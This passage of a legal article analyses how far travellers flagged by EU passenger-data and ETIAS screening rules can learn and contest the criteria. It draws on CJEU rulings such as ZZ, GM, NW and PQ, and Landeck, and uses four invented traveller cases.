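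Even Irion's list of nine changes that States had to make after the judgment does not include explaining hits. One reason for the neglect may be that anyone can read in a law how long authorities may keep data, whereas a failure to explain comes to light only if a passenger discovers her hit and complains. Ireland legislated most recently, in November 2026, but its PIU's published notice to passengers does not mention criteria. Unless the unit tells flagged passengers more, it falls short even of the narrow reading.

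## Reasons and evidence in court

A traveller who goes to court can learn more than one who only writes to the authorities. In paragraph 211 of the PNR judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a judge reviewing an authority's decision must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence behind it, including the pre-determined criteria and how the programs that apply them work. The traveller must be able to examine them too, "except in the case of threats to State security". Under paragraph 210, the authorities may withhold the criteria from her only during the administrative procedure.

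The Court set out this rule in a challenge by the Ligue des droits humains to a Belgian statute, not in a case brought by a flagged passenger. No PIU therefore had to produce a criterion, and no judge had to decide how to disclose one to a claimant. The Court took the rule from its earlier rulings on people whom States had turned away without disclosing why. Those rulings, and two later ones on classified files in Hungary, are the best guide to what a claimant would see.

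### What the traveller sues over

Paragraph 211 refers to a "decision adopted by the competent authorities". An arrest or a seizure of goods easily fits that description. A baggage search that finds nothing may produce no document, and national law determines whether the passenger from São Paulo can challenge it as a decision.

She could also sue the PIU for using her data unlawfully. Paragraph 211 should be read to cover such a claim, although a government might object that there is no decision to review. Paragraph 210 describes the passenger's right to go to court as a way of contesting the criteria themselves, and that right would be of little use if only people with a formal decision could see what they were contesting.

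The traveller's access to the file also depends on the subject of her lawsuit. If she sues over the PIU's refusal of her access request, the dispute is about whether she may have the data, so disclosing them during the proceedings would end it. The judge may then have to read the file without her, and the PIU can rely on the five grounds in Article 15 LED. If she challenges the search, the hit is part of the case she has to answer, and she can rely on paragraph 211. A traveller who has the choice should therefore challenge the search as well as the refusal of access.

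### ZZ and the essence of the grounds

Paragraph 211 cites the CJEU's *ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013). ZZ, a French and Algerian national, lived lawfully in the United Kingdom from 1990 to 2005 and had eight children with his British wife. In August 2005, after he had left for Algeria, the Home Secretary cancelled his right of residence. When he travelled back in September 2006, the authorities refused him entry on public security grounds and removed him to Algeria.

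ZZ appealed to the Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC), a British court that can hear evidence in secret. SIAC dismissed the appeal in two judgments. It published one and gave the other only to the government and to two special advocates, lawyers who represented ZZ's interests in the closed hearings. In the open judgment, SIAC acknowledged that ZZ had learned "little of the case against" him. He knew that items he admitted owning had been found in Belgium in 1995, in premises that were rented by a known extremist and also held arms and ammunition. SIAC found some of his explanations credible but rejected his denial that he had been active in the network of the Armed Islamic Group, for reasons given only in the closed judgment.

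The English Court of Appeal asked whether ZZ had to learn the essence of the grounds even if disclosing it would harm State security. The Court of Justice held that he did, and set out what a national judge has to do:

1. The authority must prove that full disclosure would harm State security. The judge may not presume it.
2. The judge examines that claim independently, with access to all the grounds and evidence.
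3. If the claim fails, the authority may either disclose the missing material or keep it secret. If it keeps it secret, the judge decides the case on the disclosed material alone.
4. If the claim succeeds, the judge may take the secret material into account, but the person must learn the essence of the grounds "in any event".

The Court required less disclosure of the underlying evidence than of the grounds. A State may withhold evidence if disclosure would endanger lives or reveal methods that its national security authorities use. The judge must then consider whether the secrecy makes the evidence less convincing. ZZ therefore had to be told what the government believed he had done, but not necessarily who had said so.

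When the case returned to London, the Court of Appeal applied the ruling in full. According to Inner Temple Library's case summary, *ZZ (France) v Secretary of State for the Home Department (No 2)* (2014), the court held that confidentiality could affect how the authorities told ZZ the essence of the grounds against him, but could not justify withholding it.

It is hard to classify criteria as either grounds or evidence. If the ground for searching the São Paulo passenger was suspected drug smuggling, the rule that flagged her looks like evidence. If the ground was that her booking resembled a smuggler's, the rule is close to being the ground itself. Paragraph 211 lists the criteria under "grounds and evidence" without specifying which they are. The classification matters little in an ordinary smuggling case, where the passenger may examine both, but under a terrorism rule a State could withhold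 the evidence and would still owe her the essence of the grounds.

### Visa refusals on another State's word

In *R.N.N.S. and K.A.* (C-225/19 and C-226/19), the Court considered visa refusals that gave a reason but told the applicants almost nothing. Debrecen Sun's *A Member State which adopts a decision refusing a ‘Schengen’ visa* (2020) reports that an Egyptian living in Egypt and a Syrian living in Saudi Arabia wanted to visit relatives in the Netherlands, and that the Dutch foreign minister refused both visas on a standard form with 11 boxes. According to the Dutch law firm Prakken d'Oliveira's *EU Court of Justice strengthens obligation to motivate rejections of visa applications*, the form cited a single standard ground that combined public order, national security, public health and international relations. Hungary had objected to one visa and Germany to the other, but the form named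 neither country.

In November 2020 the Court held that a visa refusal based on another State's objection must identify that State and the specific ground of its objection. As Migration Law Clinic's *CJEU Judgment Visa Consultation and the Right to an Effective Remedy* (2020) reports, the authority must add the essence of the reasons "where appropriate". The applicant also needs the State's name to know where to contest the objection. The Court ruled that Dutch judges could not review the merits of another State's objection, so the Egyptian applicant would have had to contest Hungary's objection in Hungary.

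Under the ruling, a category such as "public policy" is not by itself a sufficient reason to give a flagged traveller, but the court did not decide how much detail is enough.

### Classified files in Hungary

Hungarian law was more restrictive than the British system in *ZZ*, because the person concerned did not even have a special advocate. In *GM* (C-159/21), the authorities withdrew a man's refugee status after two security bodies had called him a danger to national security without giving reasons. ELENA Forum, a network of asylum lawyers, reports in *Asylum seekers must be able to effectively express their views* that he could apply to see the classified information but could not use it in the proceedings. In September 2022 the Court ruled that EU law precludes such rules, according to the operative part in UNHCR's *GM v Országos Idegenrendézeti Főigazgatóság*.

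The Court applied the same reasoning to family residence in April 2024, in *NW and PQ* (C-420/22 and C-528/22). The CJEU press release *Citizenship of the European Union* (2024) identifies the two men as a Turkish and a Nigerian national, each with a Hungarian partner and at least one Hungarian child. PQ had come to Hungary in 2005 as a professional footballer and was his children's main carer. In September 2020 a security service issued an opinion, again without reasons, that his residence was contrary to national security interests. The immigration police then refused him a settlement permit because Hungarian law bound them to that opinion once the interior minister had confirmed it.

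Three parts of the ruling, which is available on the free legal database BAILII, bear on passenger screening. First, an immigration authority may not base its decision solely on another body's unreasoned opinion. A customs service that acted on a PIU notice reporting only a match would face a similar objection, because it would be defending a decision whose reasons only the PIU knew.

The Court also held that a judge's access to the file cannot replace access by the person or a representative. Hungary had relied on its judges, who could read the whole file, to protect the two men. The Court replied that the rights of the defence include the chance to comment on the information. The person or a representative must at least learn the substance of the grounds.

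A State need not give its judges the power to declassify documents. It may leave that decision to the security authority if the judge can draw conclusions from a refusal to declassify. When the authority has no good reason for secrecy, the judge ignores the secret material.

The judge in PQ's case had also asked what the "essence" of confidential grounds means. The Court referred to the "substance of the grounds" without defining it, which leaves national judges to decide case by case whether a summary contains enough information.

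FRA's *Hungary / Supreme Court / 3/2025. JEH* reports that Hungary's Supreme Court, the Kúria, changed its position in January 2025. The court had previously considered it sufficient for the judge to see the classified file. It now requires the authorities to give the person or a lawyer the essential considerations, at least where family members of EU citizens may have a right of residence. If the authorities withhold information without justification, they cannot use it against the person, and the court must in principle annul the decision. The ruling concerns immigration files, not travel criteria, but it shows that a national court can abandon an established practice of letting only the judge see secret evidence.

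### Whether a drug-smuggling rule can stay secret

Paragraph 211 gives only one reason for keeping criteria from a claimant: State security. Article 15 LED gives five for refusing access, including public security and the prevention and detection of crime. The difference is largest for rules about ordinary serious crime, such as the invented rule that flagged the passenger from São Paulo.

Drug smuggling does not normally threaten State security as the Court understands it. In its rulings on telephone and internet data, the Court has reserved that concept for activities that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism, and has refused to extend it even to particularly serious crime. The PNR judgment supports this distinction, because the Court described the purposes for which PIUs may use passenger data as an exhaustive list and excluded general monitoring by intelligence services.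 A PIU that invoked State security to protect a smuggling rule would have to explain why the rule was vital to the State's survival or essential functions.

The free movement directive at issue in *ZZ* also supports a strict reading. It requires authorities to state the public security grounds for excluding an EU citizen "precisely and in full", unless this is contrary to State security. The directive therefore distinguishes State security from public security, and the Court held that the exception must be interpreted strictly. In paragraph 211, the Court adopted the narrower term, State security. Karaiskou and Vavoula reach the same result for ETIAS and visas. They accept that profiling linked to terrorism might justify secrecy in court, but they do not accept broader public security concerns as a justification.

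Governments have serious counterarguments. The Court cited *ZZ* only "by analogy", so the exception may just repeat the wording of a different directive. In *GM*, decided three months after the PNR judgment, and again in *NW and PQ*, it described a more flexible test, in which a judge weighs the person's rights against the interest in secrecy, "in particular" where that interest relates to national security. The words "in particular" imply that other interests can count too. The Court also lets companies ask a judge to protect trade secrets, including the scoring methods of credit agencies. It would be odd to deny a police unit hunting traffickers the chance to ask for the same protection.

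The comparison with credit agencies, however, supports having a judge weigh each case, not a blanket rule of secrecy. Even under the flexible test, the person must always learn the substance of the grounds. Paragraph 211 is the only one of these passages that deals with screening criteria. The Court knew that PIUs use these criteria largely against serious crime, and it could easily have added public security to the exception.

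Under the current wording, an authority cannot withhold a drug-smuggling rule from a claimant who challenges a decision based on it. A national judge who thought this too generous could ask the Court of Justice to reconsider. If the Court moved towards the flexible test, the passenger would probably still learn that her booking date, payment and route had counted, but she might not learn the points or the threshold.

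If she saw the whole invented rule, and not just a list of her own three features, she would learn that it deducts three points for earlier trips on the same route "for the same employer". A consultant who flies to São Paulo every month gets this deduction, but someone who flies there just as often to see her sister does not. The rule may therefore weigh more heavily on people with family in Brazil. She could not have learned about the deduction from her own booking, because she did not receive it.

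A gang could in theory obtain a complete rule by bringing a lawsuit, which is a real danger to the PIU. But the courier would have to sue under his own name, over a decision that had already gone against him, and wait for a hearing. The PIU could replace the rule in the meantime. Paragraph 211 covers only the grounds and evidence behind the contested decision, so he would not see the unit's other rules. The objection remains strong where a rule describes a method that PIUs cannot easily replace.

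A State can invoke the exception for rules about terrorism, but it would have to prove the harm. The passages of *ZZ* that paragraph 211 cites stop just before the Court's holding on the essence of the grounds, so a government might argue that a PNR claimant has no right to be told that essence. *NW and PQ* makes that argument difficult, because the Court derived the same minimum from Article 47 of the Charter itself.

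### What each way of handling secrets costs the claimant

When secrecy does survive a judge's scrutiny, courts have several techniques for dealing with it. The choice affects how well the claimant can answer.

| Technique | Who sees the secret material | What the claimant loses |
|---|---|---|
| Judge-only review | The judge | Any chance to answer it |
| Approved summary | The judge; the claimant sees an outline | The sources and detail, and any means of checking the outline |
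| Special advocate | The judge and a lawyer whom the State appoints | Free contact with that lawyer after the lawyer has read the file |
| Disclosure to her own lawyer only | The judge and her lawyer | Open discussion of the file with her lawyer |
| Exclusion of the material | The judge, who then disregards it | The chance to find out what it was |

Under *GM* and *NW and PQ*, it is not enough for the judge alone to see the evidence. The passenger from São Paulo shows why. A judge who reads that she paid in cash has no reason to doubt it, and she does not know that the card statement she has at home is relevant.

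A special advocate can question witnesses and argue that the evidence is weak, which the judge cannot easily do while staying neutral. But under the SIAC procedure described in *ZZ*, the advocate may talk freely to the appellant only until the government hands over the closed material. After that, the appellant may write to the advocate through a lawyer, but the advocate can only acknowledge receipt unless SIAC permits more. ZZ's two advocates had discussed only the open evidence with him. Someone facing this procedure should therefore tell the advocate everything that might matter, including how she paid and why she chose the route, at the start, when neither of them knows which facts are in dispute.

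The advocate is also not the appellant's lawyer in the usual sense, because under British law he is not responsible to the person whose interests he represents. It is therefore unclear whether informing him would satisfy *NW and PQ*, which allows a State to inform either the person or "his representative". A lawyer she chose, who accepted a duty of confidentiality, would fit that phrase better than one the State appointed. A State that relied on special advocates alone would still have to give her a summary of the grounds, as *ZZ* requires.

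The usefulness of a summary depends on the official who drafts it. From "Your travel pattern gave rise to suspicion", a traveller would learn nothing beyond the fact that she was searched, but "You bought an indirect ticket in cash a few days before departure" would let her correct a mistake. SIAC must approve a summary before the appellant receives it, but it checks that the text gives away no secrets, and that check would not show whether the appellant can use the summary.

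Exclusion would often win the case for the claimant. If a PIU withheld its rule without justification, customs might have nothing left to justify the search. But a claimant who wants to show that the rule discriminates would leave court without having seen it, and the PIU could go on using it. The SIAC rules deal with that situation better. If withheld material might support the appellant, SIAC can direct the government to make concessions. A court in a passenger's case could similarly treat the alleged discrimination as conceded if the PIU refused to produce the rule and any figures on whom it selects. EU law requires only that the judge draw "the appropriate conclusions", which allows this but does not oblige any court to do it.

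### Refusal forms for ETIAS and visas

An applicant refused an ETIAS permit will receive a written decision, so she will not have to prove that there is a decision to challenge. The quality of that decision depends on a standard form. Karaiskou and Vavoula divide the form's grounds for refusal into concrete ones, such as missing an interview or a deadline for sending more information, and vague ones, which cover security, illegal immigration and epidemic risks. A match with a screening rule would normally lead to refusal on one of the vague grounds.

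The form improves on the visa form in *R.N.N.S. and K.A.* It has one ground for passports listed as lost, stolen or invalidated in the Schengen Information System, the EU's shared police and border database, and another for people listed there because a State has banned them from entry or stay. If another State's negative opinion led to the refusal, the form names that State. It also has a box for the facts and further reasoning. Under the rules reproduced in Lexaris' *Monitoring Gesetzessammlung*, a collection of legislation, an official must complete this box before the software will produce the refusal.

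Software can check that the box contains text, but not that the text explains anything. An official could write either of these invented statements:

- "Following an individual assessment, the applicant poses an illegal immigration risk."
- "People with your occupation and place of residence have often overstayed. When we asked about your work and your return, you sent no evidence of a job."

The first only restates the ground. The second lets the applicant send an employment contract or dispute the comparison, but it reveals two fields of an indicator. Karaiskou and Vavoula doubt that applicants will get enough information, and warn that the screening rules may be completely opaque and therefore impossible to contest. They propose that a refusal based on data in another system should name that system and, where its rules permit, the State that entered the data. The applicant would then know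 where to seek a correction.

Their warning is a fair prediction of practice, but they underestimate what a court could do with an empty explanation. A judge who applied *R.N.N.S. and K.A.* could annul a refusal that contained only the first statement, without deciding whether the applicant was a risk. However, the National Unit could then refuse her again with a better-worded explanation. She would also have to bring the case from outside the EU, under the law of the State that refused her, and many people would not do that for a holiday.

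Visa applicants are worse off because the EU plans to add similar profiling to the Visa Information System, its database of visa applications, but has not adapted the refusal form. The form that *Regulation (EU) 2019/1155 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) introduced has 17 boxes. According to Karaiskou and Vavoula, an official could tick any of four of them after a profiling hit without mentioning the software. These four cover threats to public policy or internal security, threats to public health, threats to international relations, and reasonable doubts about whether the applicant will leave on time. The form separates grounds that shared one box in the Dutch case. But it refers to "one or more Member States", so an official has to add the name of the objecting State, and officials do not appear to be required to fill in the space for additional remarks.

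Riehle (2025), in *Protecting Applicants’ Rights Ahead of ETIAS Launch*, reports that the ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board had issued a note on the right to an effective judicial remedy, which the EDPS announced in early November 2025. The note covers clear reasons for refusals, access to the file, and transparency where a decision relies on sensitive data or algorithmic profiling. The part on profiling may be the most useful to applicants, because the required public notice does not cover it. National authorities and EU agencies were examining the note at the end of 2025. The board only advises, so they can depart from the note, but an applicant could cite it to a judge as evidence of what the bodies that monitor ETIAS consider necessary.

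### When Frontex holds the evidence

An ETIAS lawsuit would also raise a problem that a PNR case does not, because the applicant sues over the National Unit's decision in a national court, but Frontex, an EU agency, writes the indicators. The judge would have to obtain the indicator from Frontex before the applicant could examine it. If the applicant argued that the indicator itself was unlawful, the judge would have to refer the question to the Court of Justice, because only that court can invalidate acts of EU bodies.

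The State security exception should rarely help Frontex in such a case. The ETIAS Regulation defines a security risk to include threats to public policy and to international relations, which is much wider than State security. An official who cites a security risk has therefore not shown that disclosing the indicator would endanger the State. The other two kinds of risk concern overstaying and disease.

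A recent ruling suggests that the Court of Justice is prepared to make Frontex disclose evidence. SIPOTRA's *The Luxembourg Showdown* (2026), a commentary on two judgments against the agency, describes the case of Hamoudi, who said he had been the victim of a pushback, an expulsion without any procedure. The Court set aside the dismissal of his claim and required Frontex to disclose all the information it held about the place and circumstances of the alleged pushback. Hamoudi faced the same difficulty as a refused ETIAS applicant would, because the agency he was suing held most of the evidence. But he sued Frontex directly in the EU courts, whereas an ETIAS applicant who challenges a National Unit would need the national judge to ask for the indicator.

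## What four flagged travellers could find out

The rights to notice, access, indirect access, explanation and a court hearing work differently when a traveller tries to use them together. Four invented cases show how much a traveller could learn from each right.

### The four travellers

Tomás pays cash for tickets from São Paulo to Brussels three days before departure. He is travelling with his wife and two small children, and the route has a long connection. Under the invented rule he scores 6. A reviewer at the Belgian PIU sees the children on the booking, finds no reasonable suspicion and discards the hit. Nobody stops him at the airport or tells him about the hit.

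The passenger from São Paulo scores 6 for the same reasons, but she travels alone and the reviewer upholds her hit. Customs officers question her, search her suitcases, find nothing and let her go.

Suppose ETIAS is running, and Aisha, a 24-year-old hotel worker from Malaysia, applies for an ETIAS permit to visit Portugal. A screening rule flags her based on her age range, city and job group, and the Portuguese National Unit refuses the permit because it considers her an illegal immigration risk.

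Marco, an Italian citizen, lands in Brussels from Istanbul, and the border police refuse him entry on State security grounds. He does not know that a terrorism rule flagged his booking or that an intelligence service sent a warning about him.

| | Tomás (hit discarded) | São Paulo passenger (searched) | Aisha (permit refused) | Marco (entry refused) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The PIU's web page | The PIU's web page; a later notice is open to argument | A written refusal with a ground | A written refusal that may cite only State security |
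| Access | His booking; the PIU may stay silent about the hit | Her booking; the PIU may stay silent about the match | Her application, and the hit unless a restriction applies | His booking; silence about the rest |
| Indirect access | Probably the minimum reply | The minimum reply, perhaps with news of a correction | A complaint to the national authority or, about Frontex, to the EDPS | The minimum reply, perhaps from the body that oversees intelligence |
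| Explanation | None | How the criteria work; perhaps what led to the hit | The facts on the refusal form; perhaps more under the GDPR | How the criteria work, in general terms |
| Court case | Little prospect of starting one | The whole rule, if the judge treats the search as a decision | The facts and, if Frontex produces it, the indicator | The essence of the grounds, probably without the rule |

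### The surprising results

Tomás may find more at the PIU than the passenger whom customs searched, because the unit may keep a discarded hit for longer than a confirmed match. But he has no reason to ask and little time to do so, since, as Thönnes notes, the Court of Justice cut the storage period to six months in ordinary cases.

The discarded hit also gives him some protection. In the PNR judgment, the CJEU held that the police need new circumstances to justify a later request for the record of a passenger whom the screening had cleared. Tomás cannot check whether they had any, but a supervisory authority could, perhaps even after his booking data has been deleted. The PNR Directive requires PIUs to log every consultation and disclosure of the data, keep the logs for five years and show them to the authority on request. If an entry still identifies Tomás, the authority could see who opened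 his record and for what purpose, though it might tell him only that it had made the necessary checks.

Nobody owes Tomás an explanation, and that matters even though nothing happened to him, because a badly written rule shows up mainly in cases like his. If a rule picked out families from one community and reviewers cleared all of them, none of the families would know enough to complain, and only an inspector could notice the pattern.

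Of the four travellers, Marco has the firmest right to some account of the case against him, even though he faces the gravest suspicion and the strongest claim to secrecy. He has a formal decision, and *ZZ* entitles him to know at least the essence of the grounds for it. The passenger from São Paulo could in principle see far more, including the points and the threshold, but she first has to persuade a judge that there is a decision to review.

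### Having to sue to learn whether to sue

Her position involves a circle, which follows from three premises:

1. To contest a criterion, she has to know that a criterion flagged her.
2. Nobody is clearly obliged to tell her, and the PIU may decline to confirm a hit when she asks.
3. Only in court can she demand to examine the criteria.

She may therefore have to start a lawsuit to find out whether she has grounds for one.

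Five years before the PNR judgment, the Court of Justice of the EU held in *Opinion 1/15 of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2017) that passengers need to be told how authorities use their data so that they can ask for access, seek corrections and go to court. The opinion concerned a draft agreement to send passenger data to Canada.

An Austrian case, *Landeck* (C-548/21), illustrates the circle. According to SCL's *CJEU considers police access to data in a mobile telephone* (2024), the police seized a man's phone after the discovery of 85 grams of cannabis in a parcel sent to him. They tried twice to unlock it, without permission from a prosecutor or a court, and left the attempts out of the case file. The Court of Justice of the EU (2024) records that the owner learned of the attempts only when he heard a police officer testify. He was in court because he had challenged the seizure. If the police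 had taken the phone and put it back unnoticed, he would not have known to challenge the seizure and would never have heard the testimony.

The Court of Justice of the EU (2024) added in a note to its press release that the police should have told the phone owner before trying to open his phone. He already knew they had it, so telling him could hardly have harmed the investigation. The searched passenger can use part of that reasoning, because she knows about the search. But the phone owner would have learned nothing about police methods, whereas a courier who gets confirmation of a hit learns something about the screening. The comparison therefore supports notifying her after the search much more strongly than before it.

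A government could object that travellers who are told almost nothing still have a remedy. Since the case of BA, the refused charity worker, a person who receives the minimum reply can take the supervisory authority to court without proving, or even knowing, that the police hold anything on her. This is a real remedy, and a judge who sees the whole file may find an unlawful hit that she only suspected.

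This route helps only passengers who suspect something. Tomás does not, and the 35 requests the Dutch PIU received in 2025 suggest very few do. It is also slow. Nearly four years passed between BA's request and the Court of Justice's ruling, and a PIU would have deleted an ordinary booking long before that. The judge in such a case reviews whether the authority did its job, so a passenger could win without learning what had flagged her. She could instead challenge the search, as the phone owner challenged the seizure, and say she suspects a hit led to it, but she would risk the costs of a lawsuit on a guess.

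### Searches and interviews that are not decisions

Most of the rules on explanation refer to a "decision". The software contributed to the passenger's search, which came about in three steps, but at each step an authority can deny having made a decision that it must explain. First, the software flagged her, but a person reviewed the result, so there was no solely automated decision. The reviewer then passed on her file, which is an internal step. Finally, customs officers searched her bags, which they can describe as a routine check that left no document.

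Aisha avoids this difficulty because a refusal is plainly a decision. But an official at the National Unit made it, so the rules on automated decisions may not apply to her either. Depending on the law, a traveller can lose the right to an explanation because an official was involved or because there was no formal act, and both are true of the searched passenger.

One objection is that human review removes the need for an explanation, because the rules on automated decisions exist to protect people from a machine that nobody checks, and reviewers check PIU hits and discard about four in five of them. Campaigners doubt how independent that review is. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022) criticises the Court for ignoring confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence of what one already believes, and a "presumption to intervene" when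 software has raised an alarm.

EDRi offers no evidence from a PIU, and the discard rate suggests that reviewers often disagree with the software. The better answer is that some of what a reviewer needs to know is not in the file. In Belgium, the PIU has 24 hours to validate a hit, according to *A Challenge to Systematic and Undifferentiated Data Collection Through Strategic Litigation*, an article by the Ligue's lawyer Catherine Forget. Even a conscientious reviewer cannot tell from the booking that the passenger took the detour to visit her sister. Human review catches only errors that are visible in the file, so an explanation helps by letting the traveller point out the others.

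A customs service would not have to give reasons for every suitcase it opens, because the duty in paragraph 210 of the PNR judgment covers only people whose hits the PIU has passed on, about one passenger in 900 at 2019 rates. The duty still applies after human review, which makes it the best protection against this gap.

*Landeck* suggests another way round the problem. Ireland, France and Norway argued that the LED did not cover a failed attempt to open a phone, because the police had not obtained any data. The Court disagreed and read "processing" broadly, reasoning that if the law depended on whether the attempt succeeded, people would lose protection and nobody could foresee which rules applied. On that reasoning, a hit and its review are processing even if the PIU discards the hit or the officers find nothing. A traveller can therefore complain of unlawful processing without identifying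 a decision. She could then claim notice, access and correction, but not an explanation, because the LED gives no right to one for processing alone.

The Austrian Federal Administrative Court has gone further under the GDPR, according to *Austrian authorities interpret GDPR access right*, a report by the law firm BDK Advokati. It held that a postal company that also dealt in addresses and marketing had to tell a person, on request, that it used profiling, even if the profiling had no legal or similarly significant effect. This is a national court's reading of a disputed provision, and it does not bind a PIU. If a National Unit argued that it need not say whether software had profiled Aisha because an official had taken the decision, she could cite this ruling.

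### Reusing a reason for secrecy

The LED gives the same five grounds for limiting notices, access and corrections. An official who has accepted one of them can easily copy it into the next refusal. An inspector may then defer to the PIU's recorded reasons, and a court to the inspector's conclusion, so that several bodies accept a reason only the PIU has examined.

Whether a reason holds depends on who would receive the information, what it is and when. Suppose that the PIU refuses to tell the searched passenger about her hit because a gang could learn that the smuggling rule is still in use:

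| When | What happens | Does the PIU's reason still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| March | She asks the PIU whether it recorded a hit | Yes, it may |
| May | The supervisory authority asks to read the rule | No, because an inspector who keeps it secret tells the gang nothing |
| September | She asks again, and the PIU has replaced the rule | Hardly |
| The next year | She asks a court to let her examine the rule | No, because only State security counts there, and this is a smuggling rule |

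An official who copied the answer from March would be wrong on each later date.

No published case about passenger screening shows this happening, but older files do. Torsten Leander lost his case in Strasbourg, and the Swedish government conceded only ten years later that it had had no grounds for treating him as a risk. The Dutch activist did better because the EDPS examined Europol's restrictions afresh.

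Defenders of secrecy can answer that if confirming a hit would help a courier, it would help him equally whichever article he cites, and whether the confirmation comes in a notice, an access reply or a letter from the supervisory authority. A PIU that refused in March and replied openly in September would also reveal that it had had something to protect.

This is a good argument for giving travellers consistent answers while the danger lasts. The PIU could avoid revealing anything through a change of answer by giving neutral replies only about recent flights. The argument does not justify withholding anything from inspectors or judges, because disclosure to them reveals nothing outside the case. A court must still make the government prove the harm, as *ZZ* requires.

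Under the PNR judgment, the police may not return to a cleared passenger's data without new circumstances. A similar rule for secrecy would require the PIU to justify an old reason for secrecy again each time it used that reason. The LED supports this approach by allowing a restriction to last only while it is necessary, but it sets no date for review.

### Notice after the event

Telling travellers later would solve this problem for the searched passenger, and the EU has demanded this of Canada. In Opinion 1/15, the Court of Justice of the EU held that a general notice on a website was enough for the systematic use of passenger data in security and border checks. But if the Canadian authority disclosed a passenger's data to other government authorities, it had to notify her individually as soon as this could no longer jeopardise an investigation.

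The new agreement follows that ruling. The *Agreement between Canada and the European Union on the transfer and processing* (2025), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, requires Canada to write individually to the passengers concerned within a reasonable time and explain how they can seek redress. The duty covers certain uses of stored data and disclosures to other bodies, where the passenger's contact details are available or can be retrieved. Members of the European Parliament approved the agreement by 521 votes to 90, with 45 abstentions. The official text gives no date for its entry into force.

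The PNR Directive does not impose this duty on the EU's own PIUs. But it is hard to see why a passenger flying from Brussels to Montreal should have a clearer right to be notified than one flying the other way. The Court based the duty on the Charter, which binds Member States when they apply EU law, and it relied on Opinion 1/15 for several other points in the PNR judgment.

Governments have some arguments against a duty to notify travellers individually. The Court did not repeat the duty when it interpreted the directive, and it may have required more of Canada because EU courts and supervisory authorities have no authority over Canadian agencies. Under its preamble, the agreement with Canada is also not a precedent for other arrangements. A search on arrival might count as a routine border check, for which information on a website is enough.

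That last answer depends partly on how a State organises its screening. Forget describes the Belgian PIU as part of the interior ministry, with members seconded from the police, customs and the intelligence services. Sending a file to customs therefore discloses data to another authority in the ordinary sense. A PIU inside a border guard that carries out its own searches might disclose nothing to anyone, so its passengers would get no letter after the same kind of search. A law that required notice after every confirmed match would avoid this difference.

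Notifying passengers seems manageable. The German PIU's comparisons with databases and criteria produced about 214,000 cases in 2024. If reviewers had upheld 19% of them, the EU average for 2019, and the unit had written to all those passengers, it would have sent about 41,000 standard letters. A notice would help the passenger from São Paulo most. Marco and Aisha already have decisions, and Tomás would still not be told, because the PIU never passed on his file.

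### Court cases without a flagged passenger

An association that can sue in its own name does not need to find anyone who knows about a hit, and the PNR judgment came about this way. Forget writes that Belgium is unusual in letting people and associations challenge a law directly before its Constitutional Court, without a concrete dispute. Belgium does not let just anyone sue on behalf of the public, so an association must have a purpose distinct from the general interest, actually pursue it, defend a collective interest and show that the law could affect that purpose. It also has six months to file. The Ligue des droits humains filed its case on 24 July 2017, one day short of six months after the official gazette published the law.

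The case dealt with questions that no passenger would have known to ask. Neither the Ligue nor the Constitutional Court had raised the use of algorithms, but the Court of Justice asked the EU institutions about it before the hearing and later banned self-learning systems. Neither court responded to the Ligue's argument that nobody had assessed the scheme's impact before introducing it. The Ligue's lawyers worked for little or no pay against a State that often hires large firms.

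The Belgian Constitutional Court later narrowed part of the victory. It accepted a "medium" terrorist threat, level 2 on a scale of 4, as enough to justify screening all flights within the EU, citing Belgium's small territory and central position.

The Belgian procedure applies to laws and regulations, and a criterion is neither. A PIU can write a discriminatory criterion years after the six months have passed, and the Ligue would have no published text to challenge. Data protection law does not fill this gap at present. Under Article 55 LED, a person may authorise an association to complain or sue for her, but this again requires someone who suspects a hit. The GDPR lets States go further and allow associations to act without that person's authorisation. The LED has no equivalent option, but it permits national laws that protect people better, so a State could add one for police data.

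An association with that power could ask a court to examine how a PIU applies its criteria, and could seek figures on whom they select. It would probably not see the criteria in use, with good reason, because a gang could found or infiltrate an association more easily than it could arrange a convincing claim by one courier. The judge or the supervisory authority could read the criteria and report whether they passed review.

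### Logs and expiry dates for secrecy

A notice or a lawsuit helps only if someone recorded what happened. In *Landeck* the police file did not mention the attempts to access the phone, so a request to see the file would not have revealed them. PIUs, by contrast, have to document the automated comparison and the human review.

Travellers may be unable to see the documentation. The PNR Directive allows the logs to be used only for verification, self-monitoring, data security and audits, and a court in one Member State has held that people have no right to see police logs. Under the agreement with Canada, by contrast, a passenger may ask for access to recorded information confirming that the authority disclosed her data, and the authority must give legal or factual reasons if it refuses. Canada may still limit access to protect investigations or security.

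A State could combine logging with later disclosure. A PIU that withholds a match already has to record why. The law could also require it to record an expiry date, perhaps a year after the flight, when it would have to inform the traveller unless an official wrote down a current reason for further secrecy. An official could renew the secrecy if the rule was still catching smugglers, and the supervisory authority could inspect the renewals. In October 2025, 17 of the German PIU's 83 rules had been running for over a year, so renewals would not be rare, but the PIU would have to justify each one.

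For discarded hits, such an arrangement could do more harm than good, because the PIU would have to keep Tomás's name and address beyond the normal six months to write to him. The PIU could instead publish how many hits each numbered rule produced and how many of them reviewers discarded. The German government has already published some details of each rule. Tomás would still not know about his own hit, but an association or a member of parliament could see that a particular rule was nearly always wrong and ask the supervisory authority to read that rule.
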